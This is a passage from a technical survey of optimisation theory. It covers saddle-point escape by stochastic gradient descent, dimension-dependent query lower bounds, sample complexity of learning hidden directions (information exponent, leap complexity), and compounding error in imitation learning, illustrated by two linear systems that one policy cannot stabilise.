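where E denotes the average over examples. The right-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average downward curvature, and the noise is the average squared curvature, which is large when the examples disagree. In the example this gives a threshold of 0.164, close to the exact value of 1/6. A larger batch averages out some of the disagreement and raises the threshold. A much larger step size also ends the attraction, at η ≈ 1.38 in the example, but only because the steps overshoot. The run then moves far away instead of settling in a nearby minimum.

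The average distance from the saddle is misleading here because a few runs that end up very far away dominate it. At η = 0.5 the average distance grows by 5% per step. After 100 steps it is about 130 times the starting distance, while the median run is about 70,000 times closer than it started. Ziyin and colleagues therefore measure attraction with the *Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run average change in the logarithm of the distance per step. In several dimensions, close enough to the saddle for the linear approximation to hold, runs converge to the saddle if the largest exponent is negative and do not all converge if it is positive.

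They also trained a ReLU network from saddles of both types. Runs left the Type-I saddle immediately, but runs at the Type-II saddle showed no visible progress for a long time because their distance from it had to grow exponentially from a very small value.

This is consistent with the guarantee for perturbed stochastic gradient descent. That method adds its own noise, so the noise never vanishes, and its step size is too small for the attraction to occur. When the examples have Lipschitz gradients, the term ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)) in N limits the step size to order √(ρε)/ℓ̃². For a direction with average curvature −√(ρε) or lower, the threshold above is at least 2√(ρε)/ℓ̃², because no example's curvature exceeds ℓ̃ in magnitude.

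### Why some dependence on dimension remains

The lower bound of order log d for finding a leading eigenvector, mentioned in the previous section, applies to a broad class of methods. *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* considers any algorithm that learns about a symmetric matrix M by choosing vectors v and receiving the exact products Mv. The algorithm may be randomized and may choose each v based on all earlier products. Gradient methods for f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² belong to this class because the gradient (xxᵀ − M)x depends on M only through the product Mx.

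The hard matrices have the form M = λuuᵀ + W. Here u is a random unit vector, and W is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is about 2. For λ sufficiently above 2, finding the leading eigenvector of M means finding a vector close to u. After T products, the probability that the algorithm's answer has a squared overlap of at least a with u is at most a constant times

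exp(−da/(4(c₁λ²)^T))

where c₁ is a constant greater than 8. For a fixed a, this is tiny until (c₁λ²)^T is comparable to d, which requires T to be of order log d. A random vector has a squared overlap of only about 1/d with u, and no choice of queries can make the overlap grow faster than exponentially.

For a million dimensions ln d is only about 14, so the dependence on d adds little work. But gradient descent can solve convex problems in a number of steps that does not depend on d at all. An algorithm must be both random and adaptive to keep the dependence logarithmic. A deterministic algorithm needs d products in the worst case, and a random one that fixes all its vectors in advance needs on the order of d.

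The rate of Zhang and Li's curvature search has one factor of log d, so for exact gradients and a fixed accuracy it matches this lower bound up to constants. The dimension-free rate of Daneshmand and colleagues is consistent with the bound because they assume that stochastic gradients have a component along the escape direction that does not shrink with d.

The problem is harder when the leading eigenvalues are close together. *Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA* (Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht, 2018) proves that finding the r leading eigenvectors takes at least on the order of r log d/√g products, where g is the relative gap between the r-th and the next eigenvalue. The block Lanczos algorithm, which picks the best answer from all combinations of its earlier products, achieves this rate. For a single eigenvector, repeated multiplication by M alone takes on the order of log d/g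 steps, which is 100 times as many as block Lanczos when g = 0.0001.

### Limits on accuracy

Other lower bounds concern the exponent of 1/ε, and they hold even for the easier task of finding any point with a small gradient, including a saddle. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) shows that no method can improve on gradient descent's 1/ε² rate when only the gradient of f is Lipschitz, even if the method has access to every derivative of f. The faster rate of momentum therefore depends on the Hessian also being Lipschitz.

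With a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*, prove that every deterministic method based on function values and gradients needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(12/7) steps in the worst case. They start from a function that Nesterov designed to be hard for convex optimisation:

½(x₁ − 1)² + ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + …]

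Each coordinate interacts only with its neighbours. At the origin the gradient is non-zero only in x₁, so a method that moves only along gradients it has already computed can change only x₁. The next gradient also reveals x₂, and each later one reveals one more coordinate. Carmon and colleagues add a non-convex term in each coordinate that keeps the gradient norm above ε until the method reaches the last coordinate, so a chain of T coordinates takes about T steps. To cover deterministic methods that move in other directions too, they rotate the function in response to the points the method queries, so that no query reveals a coordinate early.

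The best upper bound in 2017 was 1/ε^(7/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, and its exponent exceeded the lower bound's by only 1/28. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the two bounds differ by a factor of less than two, ignoring constants. But the lower bound does not cover randomized methods, including perturbed accelerated descent. For functions with a Lipschitz Hessian, the companion paper's lower bound for randomized methods is 1/ε^1.5, which is a factor of 100 below the upper bound at the same accuracy. The construction also needs at least as many dimensions as steps, so it is of little use for problems with few parameters and very high accuracy.

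### When the algorithm sees only an approximation of the function

The goal in learning is usually to minimise the *population risk* F, the average loss over all possible data, but an algorithm can only compute the *empirical risk* f, the average over its training examples. Random errors separate the two and can give f many shallow local minima that F does not have. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, ask how large the difference can be if an algorithm given only values of f is still to find an approximate local minimum of F. They assume that F is smooth and that |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ν for every x, but f need not be smooth.

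Their algorithm averages f over small Gaussian displacements of typical size s in each coordinate, which removes narrow dips. It estimates the gradient of this smoothed function from values of f and then runs perturbed stochastic gradient descent. The choice of s involves a trade-off. Smoothing changes the Hessian of F by up to order ρs√d, and the errors in f contribute up to order ν/s². Both must stay below the curvature tolerance √(ρε), so s can be at most of order √(ε/(ρd)). The largest tolerable error is then of order

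ν = √(ε³/ρ)/d

The paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to factors logarithmic in d. If ν is larger than that, for some pairs F and f, every algorithm that makes polynomially many queries fails with high probability.

With no limit on the number of queries, the tolerance rises to order √(ε³/ρ), whatever the dimension. An algorithm can reach this by estimating the gradient and Hessian of F at every point of a fine grid, which takes exponentially many queries. Beyond this level, no algorithm can succeed on every such pair. Perturbed gradient descent decreases f by the same order, up to logarithmic factors, when it leaves the weakest saddle it has to detect, so errors of this size can hide the entire decrease. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the grid search tolerates errors of about 0.001, while a polynomial-time algorithm tolerates only about 0.000001.

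## When a slow escape limits what training can learn

The lower bounds in the previous section count queries to functions built to be hard. A slow escape can also increase the number of examples needed for an ordinary learning problem with random data. This happens when training starts close to a flat region of the loss and takes a long time to leave it.

### A hidden direction

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses a learner that looks for a single hidden direction. In the paper's main example, each input is a random Gaussian vector a in d dimensions, and its label is y = f(a·v), possibly with noise. The learner knows the function f but not the unit vector v. It keeps a unit vector x as its current guess for v. For each example, it predicts f(a·x), takes one step of stochastic gradient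 descent on the squared error, and rescales x to length one. It uses each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. This is called *one-pass* (or *online*) training.

The expected loss depends on x only through the overlap m = x·v, which is 1 when the learner has found v. For a random guess, |m| is about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, so training starts very close to the equator of the sphere, where m = 0.

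How flat the loss is near the equator depends on f. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard Gaussian variable. If f has coefficient u_j on the j-th of them, scaled to unit variance, the expected loss is

φ(m) = constant − 2(u₁²m + u₂²m² + u₃²m³ + …)

The *information exponent* k is the smallest order at which a derivative of φ is non-zero at m = 0. Here it is the smallest j ≥ 1 with u_j ≠ 0. It is 1 for the ReLU and sigmoid functions, and 2 for z² and |z|. Small changes to f can alter it. For example, z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which has a linear part.

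### How fast the overlap grows

Near the equator φ(m) ≈ φ(0) − cm^k for some c > 0. Gradient descent along the sphere changes m at the rate −φ′(m)(1 − m²), so for small m

dm/dt ≈ ck · m^(k−1)

With time measured in units of 1/(ck), the overlap m grows exponentially for k = 2 and reaches 1 after a time ln(1/m₀), where m₀ is the starting overlap. For k ≥ 3 the time is (m₀^(−(k−2)) − 1)/(k − 2). Starting from m₀ = 0.01, the time is 4.6 for k = 2, 99 for k = 3 and about 5,000 for k = 4. These formulas omit the factor 1 − m², which slows growth as m approaches 1, but for k ≥ 3 nearly all of the time passes while m is small. With k = 3, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 50 of the 99 units.

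For k = 2, this is an escape from a strict saddle. Every point on the equator is stationary for the expected loss and has negative curvature towards v, so the overlap grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The dimension affects the escape time only through ln(1/m₀) ≈ ½ ln d, as it did for the leading eigenvector.

The comparison fails for k ≥ 3, because the curvature at the equator is zero. At a random start, the curvature is of order d^(−(k−2)/2) and the slope is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so both tend to zero as d grows. For any fixed tolerance ε, a random start in high enough dimension is therefore already an approximate local minimum of the expected loss. The guarantee for perturbed gradient descent is met there before the learner has learned anything about v.

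Odd exponents cause a further problem. If k = 3, the loss near the equator behaves like −m³, which falls as m increases on both sides of zero. Gradient descent on the expected loss raises a negative overlap to zero, where it stays, so half of all random starts fail. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore state their theorems for starts with positive overlap.

### From time to samples

On the expected loss, the learner could shorten the wait by taking larger steps. One-pass training has to follow the gradient on a single example, which is mostly noise. In typical problems the noise has size of order 1 along v and a total length of order √d. This limits the step size η in two ways:

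- After T steps, the noise along v has moved the overlap by about η√T. If this is much more than the starting overlap of 1/√d, it hides the progress.
- Each step adds random movement of length about η√d in other directions. Rescaling x to length one then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2, and growth has to outpace this loss.

For k ≥ 3, each step's growth adds about ηm^(k−1) to the overlap m, and rescaling removes about η²dm. At m = 1/√d, growth exceeds this loss only if η is at most of order d^(−k/2). The escape takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps, or about d^(k−1) at the largest such η. The first limit gives the same answer, since after d^(k−1) steps of this size the noise along v has moved the overlap by about 1/√d.

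Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these thresholds are correct up to logarithms. If the number of samples is well above the threshold and the step size is suitable, the overlap tends to 1 as d grows. If the number of samples is well below the threshold, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run. The last column of the table ignores constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms.

| k | Example of f(z) | Time from overlap 0.01 to 1 | Samples needed | For d = 10,000 |
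|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 0.99 | d | 10,000 |
| 2 | z² | 4.6 | between d log d and d log² d | 92,000 to 850,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 99 | d², up to log² d | 100 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 5,000 | d³, up to log² d | 1 trillion |

The proof that training fails with too few samples tracks a single run. With high probability, the accumulated noise never exceeds a slowly growing multiple of 1/√d. The overlap then stays below a solution of the growth law that starts at about that size, and this solution takes d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to become large. If the overlap drops below zero and comes back, it restarts no higher than before, so the same bound applies. One run is enough because the flat region here is the equator. The two-sequence argument needs a second run because the stable set of a general saddle has an unknown shape.

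For k ≥ 3, the lower bound assumes that the step size η is at most of order 1/√(Td), the first of the two noise limits, where T is the number of samples. For larger steps, up to order 1/d, the same argument rules out success only when there are fewer than about d^(k/2) samples.

For k ≥ 2, training uses almost all of its data to leave the equator. Once the overlap reaches any fixed positive value, the rest of the run takes only on the order of d samples, whatever k is. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z. The plotted runs from random starts cover 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z.

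### Several directions in sequence

Labels often depend on more than one direction. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised the information exponent to this case. Suppose the inputs are random vectors of +1s and −1s, and the label is a sum of products of a few unknown coordinates, such as z₁ + z₁z₂z₃. For any ordering of the products, we can count how many new coordinates each one introduces. The *leap complexity* L is the largest of these counts, using the ordering that makes the largest count as small as possible. In the example L is 2, because z₁ introduces one coordinate and z₁z₂z₃ then introduces two more. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the products, and a new coordinate that enters through the k-th polynomial counts k times. With a single hidden direction and a single Hermite polynomial, the leap then equals the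 information exponent.

The growth law explains why new coordinates are slow to learn. At the start, a neuron's weight on each coordinate is about 1/√d. If the label is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, the gradient for the weight on z₁ is proportional to the product of the other three weights, which is of order d^(−3/2). If the label also contains the term z₁z₂, the network can learn those two coordinates first. Their weights are then no longer small, so the gradient for the weight on z₃ has only one small factor, the weight on z₄, instead of three.

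Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training of an ordinary fully connected network takes about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, up to logarithms, for almost every choice of coefficients. By this rule, z₁z₂z₃z₄ would take about d³ steps, and z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ only about d. Kernel methods, which do not learn features, need on the order of d⁴ samples for both, because the number of samples they need depends on the degree.

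They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, where each term of the label contains the previous one and makes a leap of at least 2. The proof also requires training the first layer before the second and keeping the first layer's weights within fixed limits. They proved a converse for labels that are a single product of D coordinates and networks with at most on the order of log d neurons. If training of the first layer stops too early, by a factor of a power of log d, no choice of second-layer weights predicts the label noticeably better than always predicting zero.

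Their main experiment trained both layers in the ordinary way on the label z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄ in d = 100 dimensions. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus, lasting roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The information exponent of this label is 1, so it predicts the first stage but none of the later ones.

A product of very many coordinates is an extreme case. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies a *parity*, the product of a set of s coordinates that are each +1 or −1. The learner is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained using exact expected gradients with Gaussian noise added at every step. A network with s + 1 neurons can represent the parity exactly. But unless the number of steps or another setting is exponential in s, the correlation between the trained network's output and the parity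 is almost certainly below e^(−s/18) in absolute value. The gradient is exponentially small for almost all weights, so the weights essentially follow a random walk. The noise that gets gradient descent past a strict saddle doesn't help here, because the loss has hardly any slope or curvature.

### Training that passes from saddle to saddle

The plateaus in the experiment by Abbe and colleagues suggest that training moves from one saddle to the next. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a network of two ReLU neurons trained on labels from another such network. The neurons that produce the labels have unit weight vectors v₁ and v₂, at an angle of at most 90°. The sum v₁ + v₂ is a direction of leap 1, and the difference v₁ − v₂ is a direction of leap 2.

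When both learning neurons start very small, they first turn towards v₁ + v₂ and approach a saddle where they point the same way. If the angle between v₁ and v₂ is 90°, the neurons' lengths at this saddle add up to about 1.51. The neurons then separate along v₁ − v₂, and for typical starts one ends at v₁ and the other at v₂. Every stationary point where both neurons have non-zero weights is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so this second stage is an exponential escape, as for k = 2. Li and colleagues show that, from a suitably structured start, it lasts at most a constant times log d. Their analysis uses the expected loss, so it doesn't show how many samples are needed.

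In deeper networks the first saddle can be much flatter. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study a network with L layers of weights and no biases, whose weights all start close to zero, in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^L. Along a direction of escape, the norm r of the weights therefore grows at a rate proportional to r^(L−1), which is the growth law above with depth in place of k. Starting with weights 100 times smaller adds a fixed time to the escape for L = 2, but makes it take about 100 times as long for L = 3 and 10,000 times as long for L = 4.

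Bantzis and colleagues also show that when the network leaves the saddle along the fastest direction of escape, the weight matrices of its deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds all the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). When they trained a six-layer network on images of handwritten digits, one singular value dominated each layer after the first saddle, and a second one appeared towards the end of training. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks pass through a series of saddles with gradually increasing rank, but their theorems cover only the first escape.

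### What changes when training reuses data

Other methods can estimate v from far fewer examples than one-pass training needs. For y = z³ − 3z without noise, one-pass training in 10,000 dimensions needs on the order of 100 million examples. The label is uncorrelated with z, but y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², so y is above 2 exactly when z is above 2. The average of all inputs with labels above 2 therefore points roughly towards v. About 2,300 of 100,000 examples have such a label, and the average of their inputs has an overlap of about 0.75 with v.

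Gradient descent can use this kind of information if it reuses the same examples. After the first step on an example, the weights contain that example's input multiplied by a factor that depends on its label. The second gradient on the example then depends non-linearly on the label, which can turn a label with k = 3 into one with a linear signal. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the best possible sample count with reuse is about d^max(L/2, 1). Later work improved on this for polynomials of a single hidden direction. According to *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026), two groups showed in 2024 that networks can learn these polynomials from about d samples, up to logarithms, if training reuses data.

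This trick does not work for parities because their labels take only two values, so every function of the label is a linear function of it.

### Directions that take more than a constant number of steps

Montanari and Wang study gradient descent that uses the same n examples at every step. They let n and d grow with a fixed ratio n/d and ask which hidden directions a two-layer network learns. They call a direction *hard* if the input's coordinate along it averages to zero given the label and the coordinates along all the other hidden directions. The only hidden direction is hard for y = z², because z and −z are equally likely for any given label, but easy for y = z³ − 3z, even though that function has information exponent 3. In the problem with two ReLU neurons, swapping the neurons does not change the label, so v₁ − v₂ is hard.

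Montanari and Wang proved that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the overlap between the weights and a hard direction tends to zero as n and d grow, so gradient descent does not learn that direction. The weights do change during these steps, but along hard directions they only fit chance patterns in the training examples.

The next stage of training depends on the Hessian of the training loss at the point these first steps reach. For a single neuron, the Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ over the inputs a, with weights that depend on the labels and the current predictions. If n/d is above a threshold, one negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a non-vanishing overlap with the hard direction. Below the threshold, none of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues has such an overlap. Montanari and Wang proved this for one neuron and, up to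 an error that shrinks with width, for wide networks. The result for late training also assumes that the limiting dynamics settle down.

Above the threshold, training should again behave as it does near a strict saddle. An initial overlap of about 1/√d should grow exponentially along the negative direction and take on the order of log d steps to become large. Montanari and Wang have not proved this last part, but they state it as a hypothesis, and their simulations support it.

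They computed the threshold for a single neuron that learns y = z². It depends on the neuron's activation function, and it rises during the first steps:

| Activation | At the start | After 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU (a smooth version of ReLU) | 4.35 | 5.85 | about 6.0 |
| 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), close to z² near zero | 2.0 | 3.2 | about 3.6 |

In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one near the predicted limits. The best spectral method works above n/d = 0.5. It computes an eigenvector of a matrix that is also a weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ, but with weights chosen to make the hidden direction stand out. In gradient descent, the loss function, the activation and the earlier steps determine the weights, which are generally not the best ones. With the GeLU neuron, gradient descent therefore needs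 about 12 times as many examples as the spectral method.

The same threshold explains a form of *grokking*, in which the error on new data falls long after the training error has. With a GeLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions, training did not find the direction at n/d = 5, but found it after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and after about 100 at n/d = 15. The escape is slow just above the threshold because the informative eigenvalue has barely separated from the others. At n/d = 50, learning was fast and the gap between training and test error was negligible.

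## Imitation learning and two systems that one policy cannot serve

Exponential growth near an unstable point helps gradient descent escape a saddle, but when a learned policy controls a robot, it turns small mistakes into large ones. Simchowitz and colleagues used this growth to prove a lower bound for *imitation learning*, learning to act from an expert's recorded demonstrations. Their proof relies on two simple systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need incompatible responses to the same small error.

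### The learning problem

At time step t, the system is in a state x_t, a vector of numbers such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. A *policy* π looks at the current state and chooses an action u_t, which is another vector. The next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

where f now stands for the dynamics of the system instead of an objective. The learner does not know f. It receives n demonstrations, each of which records the states and actions of an expert policy π* for H steps from a random starting state. H is the *horizon*. The expert is deterministic and the recordings contain no noise. From these recordings alone, the learner must produce a policy π̂, without trying anything out on the system or asking the expert further questions. The most common approach, *behaviour cloning*, treats this as ordinary supervised learning and fits π̂ to the recorded pairs of states and actions.

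There are two ways to measure how well π̂ imitates π*:

- The *expert-distribution error* is the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's on states that the expert visits. Simchowitz and colleagues take the root-mean-square distance at each step and add up the H steps.
- The *execution error* is the extra expected cost when π̂ itself controls the system, compared with π*. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cost is a 1-Lipschitz function of the state and action.

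We can estimate the expert-distribution error from held-out demonstrations, but the execution error matters in use. A slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly off the expert's path, where the demonstrations may not show what to do, so the next action may be worse. *Compounding error* is the growth of small action errors in this way, until the execution error far exceeds the expert-distribution error.

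### Exponential stability

Some systems amplify every disturbance on their own, like a pencil balanced on its tip, and large execution errors there would be no surprise. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore consider systems in which disturbances die out. Run a system twice, from starts x₁ and x₁′ and with action sequences u₁, u₂, … and u₁′, u₂′, …. The system is *exponentially stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for all starts and actions,

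‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C(ρ^(t−1)‖u₁ − u₁′‖ + … + ρ‖u_{t−1} − u′_{t−1}‖ + ‖u_t − u_t′‖)

The full name for this is exponential incremental input-to-state stability. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in a single action moves the next state by at most 0.02 and the state 50 steps later by at most about 0.0001. Even if every action is off by 0.01, the state is never off by more than 0.01 · C/(1 − ρ) = 0.2.

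Simchowitz and colleagues assume this property both for the system alone, where the actions are any fixed sequence, and for the system run by its expert, where the action is π*(x_t) plus a disturbance.

Neither assumption covers the system run by the learner. If that combination is exponentially stable too, and π̂ is L-Lipschitz, the execution error is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the expert-distribution error, whatever the horizon. For the constants above and L = 1, this factor is 60. A learner that knew f could avoid compounding error by considering only policies that keep the system stable, although the search might take a lot of computation. A learner that doesn't know f has no such test.

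### What earlier theory promised

Older guarantees do not mention stability. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost grows at most quadratically with the horizon. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The learner's run matches the expert's until their actions first differ. The chance of any difference within H steps is at most Hε, and the rest of the run can cost at most H, so the extra cost is at most H²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

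The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example in which a predictor errs once in 1,000 steps when it is given the correct previous output. When it is given its own previous output, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps on average, compared with the 0.1 it would make without compounding. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, queries the expert for the right action in states that the learner itself has reached. The error then grows only linearly with H if the expert can recover quickly from a wrong action. DAgger cannot be used when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings, because it needs an expert to query.

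Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a fixed set of recordings can be enough to remove the dependence on the horizon. Their learner minimises the *log loss*, the sum of ln(1/π(u|x)) over all recorded states x and actions u, where π(u|x) is the probability that the policy π chooses u in state x. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of these action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the system, and the latter are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore finds the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely. If the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the execution error is at most

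8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

R is the range of the total reward in a run. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 0.015 for runs of any length.

The proof uses the probability that the two policies choose different actions at least once during a run. This probability is the same whether the expert acts and we check at each step what the learner would have done, or the learner acts and we check what the expert would have done, because the two runs coincide until the first difference. A guarantee on the expert's states therefore carries over to the learner's states without an extra factor of H. A run with a difference loses at most R.

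If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon H, which is still better than quadratic growth. The bound also grows with H if the policies have separate parameters for each time step, since ln|Π| is then proportional to H. For experts that randomize their actions, the error generally falls only as 1/√n.

The guarantee also depends on clean demonstrations. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose action at each step is drawn from a noise distribution with probability η. Once η exceeds about 1/H, a learner with only recordings needs exponentially many demonstrations in H to match how the expert would perform without the noise. With η = 0.1 and H = 50, only about one demonstration in 200 has no noisy steps. Exponential dependence on the horizon can therefore occur with discrete actions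 too, but here it is caused by noise in the data, which is absent from the problem of Simchowitz and colleagues.

### Why exact matching fails for continuous actions

Under both guarantees, any difference between two actions, however small, counts as a complete failure. This makes sense for chess moves or words, where a learner can often choose exactly the expert's action, but less so for a steering angle, which a learner can rarely match exactly.

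Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a simple regression problem. The learner sees the noiseless values of an unknown 1-Lipschitz function at n random points in [0, 1] and must predict its value at a new random point. Neighbouring sample points are typically about 1/n apart, and the function can change by at most that much between them, so the learner can predict the value with an error of order 1/n. But a range of values remains possible at the new point, and in the worst case the probability of predicting the value exactly is zero for every n.

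Their proof draws the function at random, as a sum of more than n cosine waves with random weights. The n samples determine only n combinations of the weights. Given the samples, the value at almost any other point still has a continuous distribution, so every single guess has probability zero of being right. (Simpler families escape this problem. Two samples determine a linear function exactly.)

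For such a learner, ε equals 1 in the bound of Ross and Bagnell, so the bound allows an extra cost of H², which is more than the largest possible cost. The bound of Foster and colleagues is also uninformative here, because it needs the learner's distribution over runs to be close to the expert's in *Hellinger distance*, which compares the probabilities of individual outcomes. If the expert is deterministic and the learner has zero probability of choosing exactly the expert's action, this distance is at its maximum. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) raises the same objection to using the discrete theory for continuous control.

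Learning can succeed even when a guarantee fails. Foster and colleagues also tested log-loss cloning on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the error did not grow with the horizon. This experiment does not settle what happens in the worst case.

One way to restore exact matching is to divide the range of actions into bins and predict the bin. The learner then executes a standard action for each bin, which can differ from the expert's by up to the quantisation error ε_q. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, this error can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives conditions under which it does not. For policies that choose bins at random, the conditions are exponential stability and bin probabilities that change gradually with the state. The additional performance loss from binning is then of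 order H²ε_q.

A deterministic policy cannot meet that smoothness condition unless its action is locally constant, because even a tiny change of action changes the original action's probability from 1 to 0. Cao and Xie therefore use a version that ignores differences of a few ε_q. If the system amplifies persistent action errors by at most a factor G, their explicit condition requires LG < 1 for a deterministic expert with Lipschitz constant L. Many controllers respond to the state more strongly than this allows.

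### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The pair that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed consists of two linear systems in the plane. In system i, the dynamics are x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + u_t and the expert's action is u_t = K_i x_t. The construction has a parameter μ between 0 and ½. For μ = ½ the matrices, with a semicolon between the rows, are

A₁ = [1.5, 0.75; −0.75, 0],  K₁ = [−1.5, −0.75; 0.75, 0]

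A₂ = [−0.875, 0.75; 0, 0],  K₂ = [0.875, −0.75; 0, 0]

Without any action, system 1 moves the state (p, q) to (1.5p + 0.75q, −0.75p), and system 2 moves it to (−0.875p + 0.75q, 0).

A linear system is exponentially stable exactly when all eigenvalues of its matrix are below 1 in absolute value. Both eigenvalues of A₁ are 0.75, and those of A₂ are −0.875 and 0, so each system is stable on its own. System 1 is stable even though its first entry is 1.5, because a positive p makes q negative, and q then pulls p back toward 0. Starting from (1, 0), the distance from the origin rises to about 2.1 after three steps, falls below 1 at step ten and is about 0.00004 after 50 steps. The constant C in the definition allows this temporary rise.

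Each system is also stable with its own expert. Both A₁ + K₁ and A₂ + K₂ are the zero matrix, so each expert brings its system from any state to the origin in one step. With the other system's expert, the matrices are

A₁ + K₂ = [2.375, 0; −0.75, 0],  A₂ + K₁ = [−2.375, 0; 0.75, 0]

and any displacement along the first axis grows 2.375-fold per step. After ten steps it is about 5,700 times as large.

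Suppose that every demonstration starts on the second axis, at some point (0, q). Both experts choose the action (−0.75q, 0), and both systems move to the origin and stay there. The recordings are identical, so more of them would not help the learner tell the systems apart. A single demonstration from a point not on this axis would distinguish them, because the experts act differently there.

A linear policy that matches the demonstrations has the form

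K̂ = [a, −0.75; b, 0]

where the learner can choose a and b freely. The second column cancels the term 0.75q in both systems. In system 1, this was the term that pulled p back. By copying the expert, the learner has therefore removed the mechanism that made system 1 stable, and the first coordinate now evolves on its own:

system 1: p ↦ (1.5 + a)p

system 2: p ↦ (a − 0.875)p

System 1 is stable only when a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and system 2 only when a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a stabilizes both. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so at least one of them is 1.1875 or more in absolute value. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives 1.1875 in one system and −1.1875 in the other. The table lists the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, for several policies with b = 0 and for the two experts.

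| Policy | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Expert of system 1 | 0 | 2.375 |
| Expert of system 2 | 2.375 | 0 |
| Matches the demonstrations, a = 0 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Matches the demonstrations, a = −0.3125 | 1.1875 | 1.1875 |

A displacement that grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step grows about 5,400-fold over 50 steps, so 0.0001 becomes 0.54. Simchowitz and colleagues state the weaker bound 1 + μ/4, which is 1.125 here, while the exact minimum is 1 + 3μ/8. Any factor above 1 is enough for their argument.

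The learner's policy makes the origin an unstable fixed point in at least one of the two systems. The factor 1.1875 corresponds to the multiplier 1 + ηγ of gradient descent at a strict saddle, and the first axis is the direction of escape. The argument uses only the learned policy, so it holds for any training method.

The pair alone does not prove a lower bound. From one demonstration with q ≠ 0, a linear learner can learn how to act on the whole second axis, and a run that starts on this axis then never leaves it. Errors grow only if something pushes the state along the first axis, so the full theorem adds a non-linear learning problem that does this.

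### Why doing nothing fails to imitate

A policy that always chooses the action zero keeps both systems stable, but it fails as an imitator because the expert acts on the second axis. At (0, q), its action differs from the expert's by 0.75|q|. If q is uniform between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square error at the first step is about 0.43, however many demonstrations the learner has.

If the policy does nothing in system 2, the state moves to (0.75q, 0) instead of the origin and is then multiplied by 0.875 at each step. Its distances from the expert's states add up to at most 6|q|, even over an infinite horizon, so the execution error stays bounded as H grows, but it does not shrink as n grows. A policy that matches the demonstrations has zero expert-distribution error here, but in at least one of the systems it exponentially amplifies any displacement along the first axis.

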